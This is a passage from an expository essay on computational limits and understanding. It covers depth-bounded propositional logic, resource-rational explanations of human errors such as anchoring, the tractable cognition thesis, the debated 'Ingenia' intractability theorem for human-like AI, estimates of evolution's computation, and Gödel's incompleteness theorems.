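The information we had included neither "p is true" nor "p is false". D'Agostino and Floridi call such temporary assumptions *virtual information*. Assumptions can be nested. If the truth of q also depended on a third statement, r, we might have to assume that p is true and then, within that assumption, consider both possibilities for r. The depth of an inference is the number of levels of nesting it needs, so our original inference has depth one. Every valid inference in propositional logic has a finite depth, because assuming a truth value for every basic statement settles all the others.

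Each limit on depth defines a weaker logic in which a program can decide what follows in a limited number of steps. D'Agostino and Floridi state that at depth k this number is at most proportional to n^(2k+2), where n is the total number of symbols in the premises and conclusion. The exponent grows with k roughly because, for each extra level, the program may have to try assumptions about up to n basic statements, and go through them up to n times as new conclusions appear, which multiplies the number of steps by about n².

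| Depth allowed | Growth in steps | Time for n = 100, at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n² | 10 microseconds |
| 1 | n⁴ | a tenth of a second |
| 2 | n⁶ | 17 minutes |
| 3 | n⁸ | 116 days |

The times are worst-case upper bounds that leave out constant factors. The problem is tractable at any fixed depth, but the bound becomes exponential if depth is unlimited. D'Agostino and Floridi outline the procedure for depth zero and leave the proof for greater depths to a later paper. D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay (2013), in *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics*, prove the n² bound at depth zero for a more general system. They add that keeping deeper reasoning tractable requires limiting both the depth and which statements a reasoner may assume or derive along the way.

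This gives Hintikka's student an answer. Inferences of depth zero only spell out information we already have, and anyone who understands the words can make them easily. Deeper inferences are informative because we have to go beyond the premises to reach the conclusion. At depth zero, even statements that rule out the same possibilities can differ. D'Agostino and colleagues show that someone may know "p or q" without being able to infer "it is not the case that both p and q are false".

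Depth doesn't match how surprising people find an inference, however. Given p₁ and a thousand premises in random order, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on, we might be surprised to learn that p₁₀₀₁ is true, although the inference has depth zero. "p or not p" is obvious to most people but needs a temporary assumption. D'Agostino and Floridi accept that some deeper inferences are easy, since their claim about running time concerns whole classes of problems. The ranking also depends on which rules count as basic. If we made the three-step argument above into a single rule, it would no longer need a temporary assumption. D'Agostino and Floridi would object that the new rule merely hides the assumption. That seems right, but it is a claim about what the premises contain, and running times alone can't establish it.

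### Would an unlimited mind need to understand?

Understanding may be a way to avoid search. The carrying method spares us a table with 10²⁰⁰ rows, and the pigeonhole argument spares us from trying 10³⁰⁰³ arrangements. Ayer's being would not need these shortcuts, so it would have no use for understanding. This view fits resource rationality, which holds that minds make the best use of limited computation. Alternatively, understanding may mean grasping structure, such as the fact that carrying works for numbers of any length. An unlimited mind could grasp that too, even if it could also find every sum by search.

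The first conclusion explains why people need to understand things, but it goes too far if "unlimited" means an arbitrarily large finite computer. Such a computer can check the pigeons for any particular number of holes, but not for every number, because there is no last one. To cover all the cases, it needs a proof that uses something they have in common. It might find that proof by trying every string of symbols, and might verify it line by line without grasping the idea behind it, just as people can sometimes check a proof they can't follow. With a halting oracle, it wouldn't need a proof. It could query the oracle about a program that stops only if it finds a way to fit the pigeons, and the oracle would report that the program never stops, without giving a reason.

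The second conclusion therefore seems closer to the truth. Having the answer and grasping the structure differ even for an unlimited mind, although it could have both. Ayer's being would know that the carrying method always works, since this follows from the definitions of arithmetic. But it might never connect this fact to any particular sum, because it would already know the answer. We can test whether a child understands the method by setting a new problem, since the child can't have memorised every answer. This test wouldn't work on Ayer's being, which would get every new problem right whether it understood addition or not.

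## How much of human thinking exists because its resources are limited?

A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and mathematicians have used computers to prove that 20 moves are enough to solve any of them. The fastest human solvers need around 50. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that their methods fit into a short booklet, while the shortest solutions have so little structure that they need a gigantic lookup table. People memorise some sequences of moves and aim for intermediate goals, such as finishing one side.

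The example suggests three claims. One is that limits cause *errors*, since people make 30 unnecessary moves because they can't store the table or search for the shortest solution. Another is that limits explain the *form* of human thought, such as finishing one side first to break a huge search into smaller ones. The boldest is that limits are part of what human *understanding* is, so a being that had memorised the whole table wouldn't understand the cube as people do. Each claim needs its own evidence. Showing that tired people make more mistakes doesn't explain why people set themselves subgoals. Even a good explanation of subgoals would leave open whether an unlimited mind would lack understanding.

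### Kant and Cherniak

The idea that limits are part of understanding goes back to Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he contrasts the human intellect with one that would need no concepts. Concepts are general. The concept of an oak applies to countless trees and doesn't specify how many leaves each has, so a person has to look at a particular oak to find out. The other intellect would understand the tree's parts through the whole, whereas people have to work from the parts to the whole. Kant claims only that we can think of such an intellect without contradiction, not that one exists.

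Kant therefore ties concepts to a finite mind, but by "finite" he means that the mind has to receive its objects from outside, not that it is slow. An arbitrarily large finite computer would still get its data from a camera and sort it under general descriptions, so it would have the same kind of intellect as ours. No amount of computation would give us the other kind Kant describes, which would have its objects just by thinking of them.

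Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) uses limits on computation to argue against the assumption of logical omniscience, that people believe everything their beliefs imply. Suppose someone has 138 independent beliefs and wants to check that they are consistent by going through every combination of true and false. A computer that checked one combination in the time light takes to cross a proton would not finish in twenty billion years. But someone who drew no conclusions from "it is raining" would hardly count as believing it. Cherniak concludes that a believer must make some of the appropriate inferences, but not all.

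Cherniak also argues that people miss connections because they store beliefs in compartments and search only a few at a time. Before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that mould leaves clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that no bacteria grow in a clear spot, but they didn't conclude that the mould might be producing something that kills bacteria. Limits explain both this error and the form of thought behind it. People need compartments because searching every belief for every question would take too long. But neither the error nor the compartments show that limits are part of understanding, because a mind that drew every conclusion would also meet Cherniak's minimum for having beliefs.

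### From three limits to human intelligence

Griffiths argues that limits on time, computation and communication explain many of the features we associate with human intelligence.

People have little *time* to learn. They must learn to recognise a tiger from few examples, because they would not survive thousands of encounters, and a whole life provides less than a million hours of experience. The language model GPT-3 was trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly what a person would say by talking without a break for 5,000 years. To learn from much less, people need a good *inductive bias*, which means everything that influences a learner's conclusions other than the data.

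Evolution may supply much of this bias. Griffiths compares evolution to *metalearning*, in which an inner loop learns individual tasks and an outer loop improves the starting point. Suppose each task is to guess a hidden number, and the learner has time for one correction, which halves its distance from the target. If the targets are 4 and 6, a learner that starts at 0 ends up off by 2 and 3, while one that starts at 5 is off by only 0.5 each time. The outer loop finds this better starting point. The argument assumes that the tasks are similar to those that earlier generations faced. If the targets could be any numbers, no starting point would help much.

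People also have limited *computation*, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity. Griffiths uses this to explain why people break problems into parts. Suppose a plan has ten steps with four choices at each. A complete search covers 4¹⁰ plans, or about a million. Someone who knows a good halfway point can search for two five-step plans instead, which means checking only 2 × 4⁵ = 2,048 plans. An unlimited planner wouldn't need the halfway point. Some moves by AI systems have seemed alien to Go experts because the experts couldn't identify a goal behind them.

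Breaking a problem into subgoals helps only if the problem has useful halfway points and finding them takes less computation than they save. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* models people as choosing subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning. The model predicted people's subgoals well in a large behavioural experiment.

The third limit is on *communication*. People can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they need language, teaching and institutions to build on what others have learned. Griffiths uses an algorithm called a particle filter to show how a group could learn more than any of its members. Each person holds one theory, and each member of the next generation picks someone to learn from, favouring people whose theory explained the latest evidence well. Suppose 50 people believe theory A, 50 believe theory B, and the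 new evidence is four times as probable if A is true. In the next generation, about 80 people will believe A and 20 will believe B. Bayes' rule gives the same proportions as probabilities for someone who initially thought A and B equally likely. After a second, equally strong piece of evidence, about 94 people will believe A. Nobody has to do the calculation, but people must be able to recognise who has succeeded and learn from them.

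Griffiths accepts that all three limits also apply to other animals. Mice have short lives, small brains and no way to copy what their brains contain, but they have not developed schools. The limits may explain why fast learning, subgoals and culture are useful, but something else must explain why humans developed them so much further. Griffiths also says that subgoals are not a necessary part of intelligence, so his argument is mainly about the form of human thought. In his talk *Humans* (2019), he comes closer to the boldest claim, saying that managing scarce resources is part of what gives people their characteristic kind of intelligence.

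### Errors that save time

If resource rationality is right, many apparent errors in human thinking come from making good use of limited computation. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) turns this idea into a general method for studying the mind. Researchers specify a problem, the mental operations available and the resources each one uses. They then work out the best strategy under those conditions and compare it with what people do.

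Griffiths illustrates this with Russian roulette. Suppose someone decides whether to play by imagining possible outcomes. If they imagine each outcome as often as it would really happen, one in six will include the bullet, and they need 38 samples to be 99.9 per cent sure of imagining it at least once. (Griffiths says about 51.) With only a few samples, it is more reliable to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how much is at stake. If death matters a thousand times as much as the prize, over 99 per cent of the samples will include the bullet, and two are enough to be that sure. But people who think this way will overestimate the chance of rare disasters, such as shark attacks.

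Another error is *anchoring*, in which people's estimates stay too close to a number they have just considered. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. People then estimated the percentage, and they gave higher estimates when the wheel had shown a higher number.

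Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, models an estimate as a first guess followed by small random adjustments. The person always accepts an adjustment that makes the estimate more probable, given what they know, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable. After enough adjustments, the first guess no longer matters. But each adjustment takes time, so the best number of adjustments, t*, is the one that minimises the total cost:

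```
t* = argmin  [ expected error after t adjustments + γ × t ]
        t
```

where γ is the cost of one adjustment. Suppose the first guess is off by 10 and each adjustment halves the error.

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Total cost if γ = 1 | Total cost if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 4.25 | 10.25 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 4.625 | 12.625 |

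An agent adjusting a first guess does best to stop after three adjustments if each carries a penalty of 1, and after one if each carries a penalty of 3. Either way, its final estimate is biased towards the first guess.

*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) tested whether people respond to these costs. Online participants saw a bus timetable and ten earlier departure times, then predicted when a man who had just reached the stop would get on a bus. They could earn up to 100 points per prediction towards a cash bonus. Depending on the condition, they lost 0 or 30 points per second, and 0 or 10 points per unit of error.

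The first experiment supplied no anchor, so the researchers inferred one from the pattern of answers. In the second, participants first said whether the man would leave before or after a particular time. The researchers kept 24 of 30 participants in the first experiment and 43 of 60 in the second. Most of those excluded had misunderstood the task. The researchers measured how far each prediction moved from the anchor towards the actual departure time.

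| Condition | Adjustment, no anchor supplied | Adjustment, anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Only errors cost points | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Neither costs points | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both cost points | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Only time costs points | 19.6% | 24.5% |

As the model predicts, people adjusted more when errors were penalised and less when time was. The percentages don't show how irrational people were, because the departure times were partly random. Even the best possible predictor would tend to guess too late when the bus left early and too early when it left late. The differences between conditions are better evidence. But people weren't simply maximising points. When only time was penalised, they still adjusted by about a fifth or a quarter of the distance, although the best strategy was to click immediately. Lieder and colleagues note that with only two levels of each penalty, they can't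 tell whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

Other evidence is mixed. Lieder cites experiments in which time pressure, alcohol and a second mental task made people adjust less. But *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that waking people at night did not increase anchoring, although grogginess should make careful adjustment harder. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* instead attributes anchoring to giving too much weight to earlier beliefs. To account for the bus experiments, this theory would also have to explain why that weight changes when people lose points for taking longer.

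### Planning and chess

Psychologists have also studied planning by making people click to reveal information they would otherwise have to think about. In one game, a spider makes three moves through a web with 16 hidden rewards, each worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. Players can reveal rewards before they move, but each click takes three seconds. The researchers calculated the best clicking strategy, including when to stop, and compared it with 48 simpler ones, such as exploring the most promising route first.

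Across four experiments, players changed their strategy when the structure of the game changed, and the optimal strategy described their play better overall than any single simple strategy. But it couldn't explain why players tended to examine places in the order in which the spider would reach them. This tendency may reflect a limit that the model left out, or it may be a mistake.

*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same kind of adaptation in over 12 million online chess games. For each position, the researchers used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a player would gain by choosing a move after a deep search instead of a shallow one. Players spent more time on positions where the gain was larger, and this tendency was stronger among better players. These decisions are far more realistic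 than the bus predictions, but the researchers didn't assign positions at random, so players may simply slow down when a position looks complicated. Russek and colleagues claim that players behave roughly as if they weighed the benefit of more thinking against the time it takes, but not that they do so consciously.

### The tractable cognition thesis

The *tractable cognition thesis*, which the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij defended in 2008, holds that people can have only those mental abilities that realistic amounts of computation allow. The thesis can count against a theory of the mind before anyone tests that theory on people. If a theory requires the mind to solve an intractable problem, it can't be right as stated, even if it correctly predicts how people handle small examples.

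One such theory is that people always make the best choice according to Bayes' rule. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) considers people who know how the evidence is produced but have to work out its probabilities themselves. Suppose a doctor must choose between treatments for disease A and disease B after seeing a test result. She knows every step of the test, and its random events are equivalent to 100 coin flips. The probability of a positive result for a patient with A is the share of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of flips that give a positive result.

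The best treatment may depend on a tiny difference between two such probabilities, so the doctor may effectively have to count sequences. Liu proves that unless one action is best whatever the truth is, no program can make the best choice for every such process in polynomial time. The proof assumes that P differs from PP, a class of problems that includes deciding whether more than half of all possible inputs make a logical formula true. It holds even if the test has only two possible outcomes.

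Settling for a good choice instead of the best one doesn't solve the problem if the choice must be good after every possible test result. If P and NP differ, no ordinary polynomial-time program can guarantee more than the doctor could by ignoring the test.

The theory can be repaired by restricting the inputs and accepting answers that are good on average. If the test has only a few possible results, the doctor can simulate a thousand patients with each disease and count how often each result occurs. She may misjudge a rare result, but she will probably do well overall. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely results, her 2,000 simulated patients will almost certainly not include the one she has to interpret. The repaired theory claims only that people can approximate Bayes' rule by sampling when there are few possible results. Its defenders would have to show that everyday problems have few possible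 results, and could test whether people do worse on problems with many.

Resource rationality faces a similar difficulty, because it has to explain where good strategies come from. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* models evolution as solving a general adaptation problem and proves that evolving resource-rational strategies is itself intractable. Such proofs concern the hardest cases, so evolution might still find good strategies, but we can't assume that it found the best ones.

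### Are the limits chosen to fit the behaviour?

Critics object that we can make almost any mistake look rational by deciding afterwards what the person was trying to gain or avoid. In the bus experiments, we could say that people kept thinking when errors carried no penalty because they enjoyed being right. If they had clicked immediately, we could have said that thinking was tiring. *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task* mentions that people who seem biased may be optimising something the experimenter doesn't know about. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain their behaviour until someone specifies what they are optimising and tests it.

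Researchers can reduce the problem by independently measuring the penalty for thinking longer. Russek and colleagues estimated this penalty from real chess games, and a simple model based on it reproduced the general pattern of players' behaviour. Researchers can also try to explain several errors with one limit. In *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, a model that takes too few samples tends to repeat its previous prediction, but it stays close to an anchor instead if the experimenter supplies one.

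Researchers can also change what a task requires while leaving people's capacity the same. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judge which of two colours is more common in a display. If one of the two is always the most common colour overall, people can ignore the other colours. The experimenters then add trials that compare two less common colours. People who were only saving effort should start tracking more colours, which people at a fixed limit could not do.

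Some mistakes have little to do with limited computation. After Griffiths's talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that people eat too much sugar even when they know it is bad for them. Griffiths agreed that his approach doesn't explain all suboptimal behaviour.

### Abstraction without human limits

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing millions of games against itself, seems to have formed abstract concepts. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that its neural network had come to represent concepts that human players use, such as king safety, without being taught them. So abstraction doesn't require human limits. If limits were part of what understanding is, we might expect machines with far more computation to need abstract concepts less, but AlphaZero is limited too. Its network is much too small to store an answer for every position, so it has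 to use features that many positions share.

Solomonoff induction is a stronger counterexample because it has no limit on computation. Many programs fit the same observations, so it still favours short ones, and a short program that predicts a long sequence must have captured a pattern in it. Unlimited computation would therefore remove the need for subgoals, but a mind with limited experience would still need to generalise. To do without concepts entirely, it would also need complete information about everything it thought about, making it more like Kant's other intellect than a very fast computer.

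## Can a human-like mind be built with the computation we can actually have?

A human brain thinks with limited computation, so running a human-like mind can't require an unlimited amount. Finding the program for such a mind might take far more computation than running it, just as opening a combination lock can take millions of tries if you don't know the combination. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that finding such a program by learning from examples is intractable. It concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may seem human but is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

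### The Ingenia theorem

The theorem takes its name from a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and a probability distribution D determines how often each pair turns up. A string of n bits describes each situation s. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, of at most K bits, that satisfies

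```
P( A(s) is in Bₛ ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)
```

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. Her method may fail most of the time, as long as it finds such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both δ and ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose n is 1,000, δ and ε are both 1/n, and 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation. Guessing then succeeds 1 per cent of the time, so the program has to succeed only 1.1 per cent of the time. The method has to find such a program only once in a thousand attempts.

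Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier in other ways. The examples contain no errors, Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method that anyone ever invents, and a suitable program is certain to exist. That program may run in polynomial time, so the theorem is compatible with the tractable cognition thesis.

An arbitrarily large finite computer could solve the problem by testing every program of up to K bits and stopping any that ran too long. The obstacle is the number of programs to search, which is about 2 × 10³⁰¹ for K = 1,000. The computer would not need many examples, although Van Rooij and colleagues list examples among the resources that would grow astronomically. If each situation has one right answer, about 3.5 million examples are enough to measure every program's success rate to within one percentage point, with 99 per cent confidence.

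The proof shows that a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, each input is a string of n bits, each answer is a single bit, and we can draw examples from a distribution. We know that either a fast program of at most k bits always gives the right answer, or no program of at most k bits is right noticeably more than half the time, and we have to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give us fast methods for every problem in NP.

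1. Suppose that some method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem in polynomial time.
2. Give it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Run it many times, test each program it finds on fresh examples, and keep the best.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

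If a perfect program exists, the method will sometimes find one that beats chance. At an average of one success per thousand attempts, the probability that 5,000 attempts all fail is below 1 per cent. If no program beats chance, the method can't find one. Repeating the method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result unless fast programs that use random numbers can solve every problem in NP.

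Van Rooij and colleagues also rule out building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly build and join separate models of language, perception and reasoning, they would have a fast method for building the whole mind.

### Does the theorem apply to people?

The distribution in Perfect-vs-Chance can be any distribution that a program can sample quickly, and it doesn't have to involve people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof uses the symbol D both for any such distribution and for the distribution of human behaviour. If D can be any such distribution, Dr. Ingenia's problem is the general problem of learning from examples, and the theorem shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists already knew. If D is the distribution of human behaviour, a method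 that learns it may fail on the examples in step 2, so the proof doesn't work.

To show that something is wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks had learned to do it well by 2012. The proof would even imply that a program can't learn to separate dark images from bright ones, which only requires averaging the brightness of the pixels.

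One case of a problem can be much easier than the worst case, so it is a mistake to treat them as equally hard. Factoring may be intractable in general, but anyone can factor 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because it is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 5¹⁰⁰⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues believe their idealised conditions give a lower bound on the real difficulty of building a human-like AI. Guerzhoy replies that perfect data make the task easier but allowing any distribution may make it harder, so the result isn't a lower bound.

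A valid proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A proof would also have to account for inductive bias. Convolutional neural networks learn quickly from photographs because they are designed on the assumption that a shape can appear anywhere in the picture. Another design might suit human behaviour as well as this one suits photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that inductive bias is not an error in the published proof, but thinks any repaired version would have to address it.

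One could try to repair the argument by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper. Some, such as cryptographic hash functions, scramble their inputs so thoroughly that a learner who saw only inputs and outputs would probably never find the rule. But the training data might also include the person's working or code for the algorithm. And an AI that couldn't predict the result of encrypting a message with a secret random key would hardly be less human-like, since other people couldn't predict it either.

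Guerzhoy's main objection seems to refute the claimed proof that human-like AI is intractable, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it is tractable. The theorem still rules out a learning method that works quickly on every kind of data, so anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable needs evidence about human behaviour or about particular methods.

Van Rooij and colleagues also predict that AI systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". This is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because a system can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right in almost all of them. If each situation is described by 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible situations, and a system that failed in only one in a billion would still fail in about 10²⁹².

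Guerzhoy's critique has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the original conclusion and adds that the sun will die before machine learning produces a human-level AI. It bases this claim on the 2024 theorem and offers no new argument about the distribution of human behaviour.

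### The argument from evolution

Evolution produced human minds on one planet in a few billion years, so a finite amount of computation was enough at least once. This counts against the broader conclusion that nobody can build such a mind in practice. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because evolution didn't learn from examples of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, turns this into a dilemma. Suppose that producing organisms with human-level language is intractable if P and NP differ. Since a physical process on Earth produced them, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks doubting that P and NP differ is more reasonable than believing in such a coincidence. It seems simpler to doubt the initial supposition. Intractability also concerns how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, and evolution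 solved one problem of one size.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, take the possibility of a coincidence more seriously. Suppose intelligent life evolves on one habitable planet in ten if intelligence is easy to evolve, and on one in 10²⁰ if it is hard. With enough planets, there will be observers either way, and all of them will find that evolution succeeded on their planet. On one view, our existence therefore favours neither hypothesis. Another view, the *self-indication assumption*, favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they predict. With the same number of planets in both cases, this multiplies the odds that intelligence is easy to evolve by 10¹⁹.

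Other animals provide evidence that depends less on this dispute. Observers must have intelligent ancestors, but they needn't share their planet with clever crows and octopuses. Both lineages split from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, and both evolved the ability to solve problems. This suggests that much of the path to intelligence is not extremely improbable. But neither evolved anything like human language, so the last part of the path might still be extremely improbable.

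The timing of evolution also suggests that few of the hardest steps toward intelligence came after the first nervous systems. Suppose intelligence requires several steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they will tend to be spread evenly over the habitable period. Ten such steps in five billion years would be about 450 million years apart on average. The first nervous systems appeared roughly 600 million years ago, so only one or two of the ten steps would be expected since then. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that arguments like these answer the objection completely or partly, depending on how we should reason about our own existence.

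### How much computation did evolution use?

*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates evolution's total computation. (TAI stands for "transformative AI".) Cotra multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by about 10²⁵ operations per second for all the nervous systems alive at one time, which gives about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave this estimate only 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast.

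The largest published estimate of the computation used to train an AI model is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, the computation used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year.

```
remaining factor = 10⁴¹ / (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴
years at fivefold growth = ln(2 × 10¹⁴) / ln 5 ≈ 20
```

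Training runs would therefore match Cotra's estimate around 2045 if this growth continued, but it almost certainly can't. Even if the price of an operation halved every two years, and so fell about a thousandfold by then, such a run would cost about 2 × 10¹¹ times as much as xAI spent on Grok 4.

The comparison bounds only the computation needed to repeat evolution's search by brute force, no more efficiently than evolution did it. Engineers can select for intelligence directly, whereas evolution selected animals for leaving offspring, whether or not they were intelligent. Engineers can also calculate how to adjust each number in a neural network to reduce its errors, instead of waiting for a helpful mutation, and they can train the network on what people have already written.

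A single person's learning takes far less computation. Cotra estimated that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations from birth to the age of 32, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already designed, and Cotra's estimate leaves out the computation needed to find that design.

An estimate of 10⁴¹ operations may be too low even as a bound on brute force. It includes only the computation done by nervous systems, but a simulation of evolution would also need bodies and an environment. It is also too low if evolution on Earth was unusually lucky. If evolution succeeds on only one suitable planet in a billion, an engineer who repeated it blindly should expect to need about 10⁵⁰ operations.

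### What learning has achieved

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, as the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. To make this score comparable with those of other models, the foundation used the same standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) that it uses for models from any company.

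This result can't refute the theorem, because the test has a fixed set of environments and the theorem concerns the hardest distributions as situations become more complex. A high score also doesn't show that a system thinks like a person, because a program can win a game in a way no person would. But van Rooij and colleagues also predicted that such systems' performance could not scale up to situations of human-level complexity. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months is evidence against that prediction, at least for small artificial worlds. It is much weaker evidence about situations like their example, in which someone plays chess, works out why the opponent left angrily, and later uses the episode in a novel.

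On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation doesn't treat the two scores as comparable. But both used the same trained model, so the difference can't be due to more computation during training.

### More computation or better methods?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which exploit growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers tried to build expert knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. This helped at first, but as computers became faster, programs that relied more on search or learning overtook the ones built on expert knowledge.

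The lesson favors general methods, but generality alone isn't enough. Levin search is as general as a method can be, yet it is useless for finding long programs. Sutton notes that successful vision networks kept the idea of convolution, although they dropped much of what researchers had built in by hand. His argument is therefore compatible with Guerzhoy's point about inductive bias, because a few broad assumptions can make learning much faster without specifying what the learner will find.

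Researchers measure improvements in methods by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. We can combine this with Epoch AI's figure of fivefold yearly growth in training computation to estimate how much progress comes from methods and how much from computation. Because the two gains multiply, the share due to methods is the logarithm of their yearly gain divided by the logarithm of the total yearly gain.

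| Computation needed halves every | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly gain from computation | Share due to methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 5 times | 51% |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 5 times | 39% |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 5 times | 27% |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts results from many tests on a single scale. Its estimates of the gain from better methods are higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

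This division assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that this is often false. Earlier work implied that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested important improvements on small models and searched the literature for others, but together these explained a gain of less than a hundredfold at small scale.

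Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. It would have looked like a modest improvement in a small experiment, and researchers without large computers would have gained little from it. But if the field had kept using LSTMs, much of the extra computation since then would have been wasted.

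## Can a finite reasoner prove what it cannot prove?

A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A program can check whether a text is a correct proof in the system, so it can also list all the theorems by checking every possible text. The standard example is *Peano arithmetic* (PA), which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for induction: if something is true of 0, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every whole number. PA is a finite reasoner in the sense that a short program generates all its theorems, though its proofs can be any length.

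In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to make statements about numbers describe proofs. Any text stored on a computer is a long number, so every statement and every proof has a code number. A calculation can check whether one number is the code of a proof of the statement with another code, and PA can express any such calculation. Logicians write □A for "PA proves A", as shorthand for a long but finite formula about numbers.

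### Gödel's sentence

Gödel needed a sentence that is true exactly when PA doesn't prove it. Consider formulas with a blank x, such as "x is even". Each has a code number, so we can fill the blank in a formula with the formula's own number. Now take the formula "PA does not prove the sentence we get by filling the blank in formula number x with x", and let g be its number. If we fill its blank with g, we get a sentence about what happens when we fill the blank in formula number g with g. But that is what we have just done, so the sentence is about itself. It is usually called G, and PA proves

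```
G ↔ ¬□G
```

where ↔ means "if and only if" and ¬ means "not".

Suppose PA proves G. Then PA also proves □G, because checking a given proof is only a calculation. But G implies ¬□G, so PA would prove a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove G, which means G is true. A variant that J. Barkley Rosser found in 1936 gives the *first incompleteness theorem* in its usual form: every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. By the *second incompleteness theorem*, no such system can prove its own consistency.

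The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against concluding that some truths have no proof in any system. For any statement PA can't prove, some other system can, if only by taking it as an axiom. The theorems also don't apply to some useful theories. Arithmetic with addition but not multiplication has a complete set of axioms, and so does Euclidean geometry.

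PA is consistent exactly when a program that searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1 runs forever. A halting oracle could therefore determine whether PA is consistent, but it would not provide a proof.

### How PA derives its own limit

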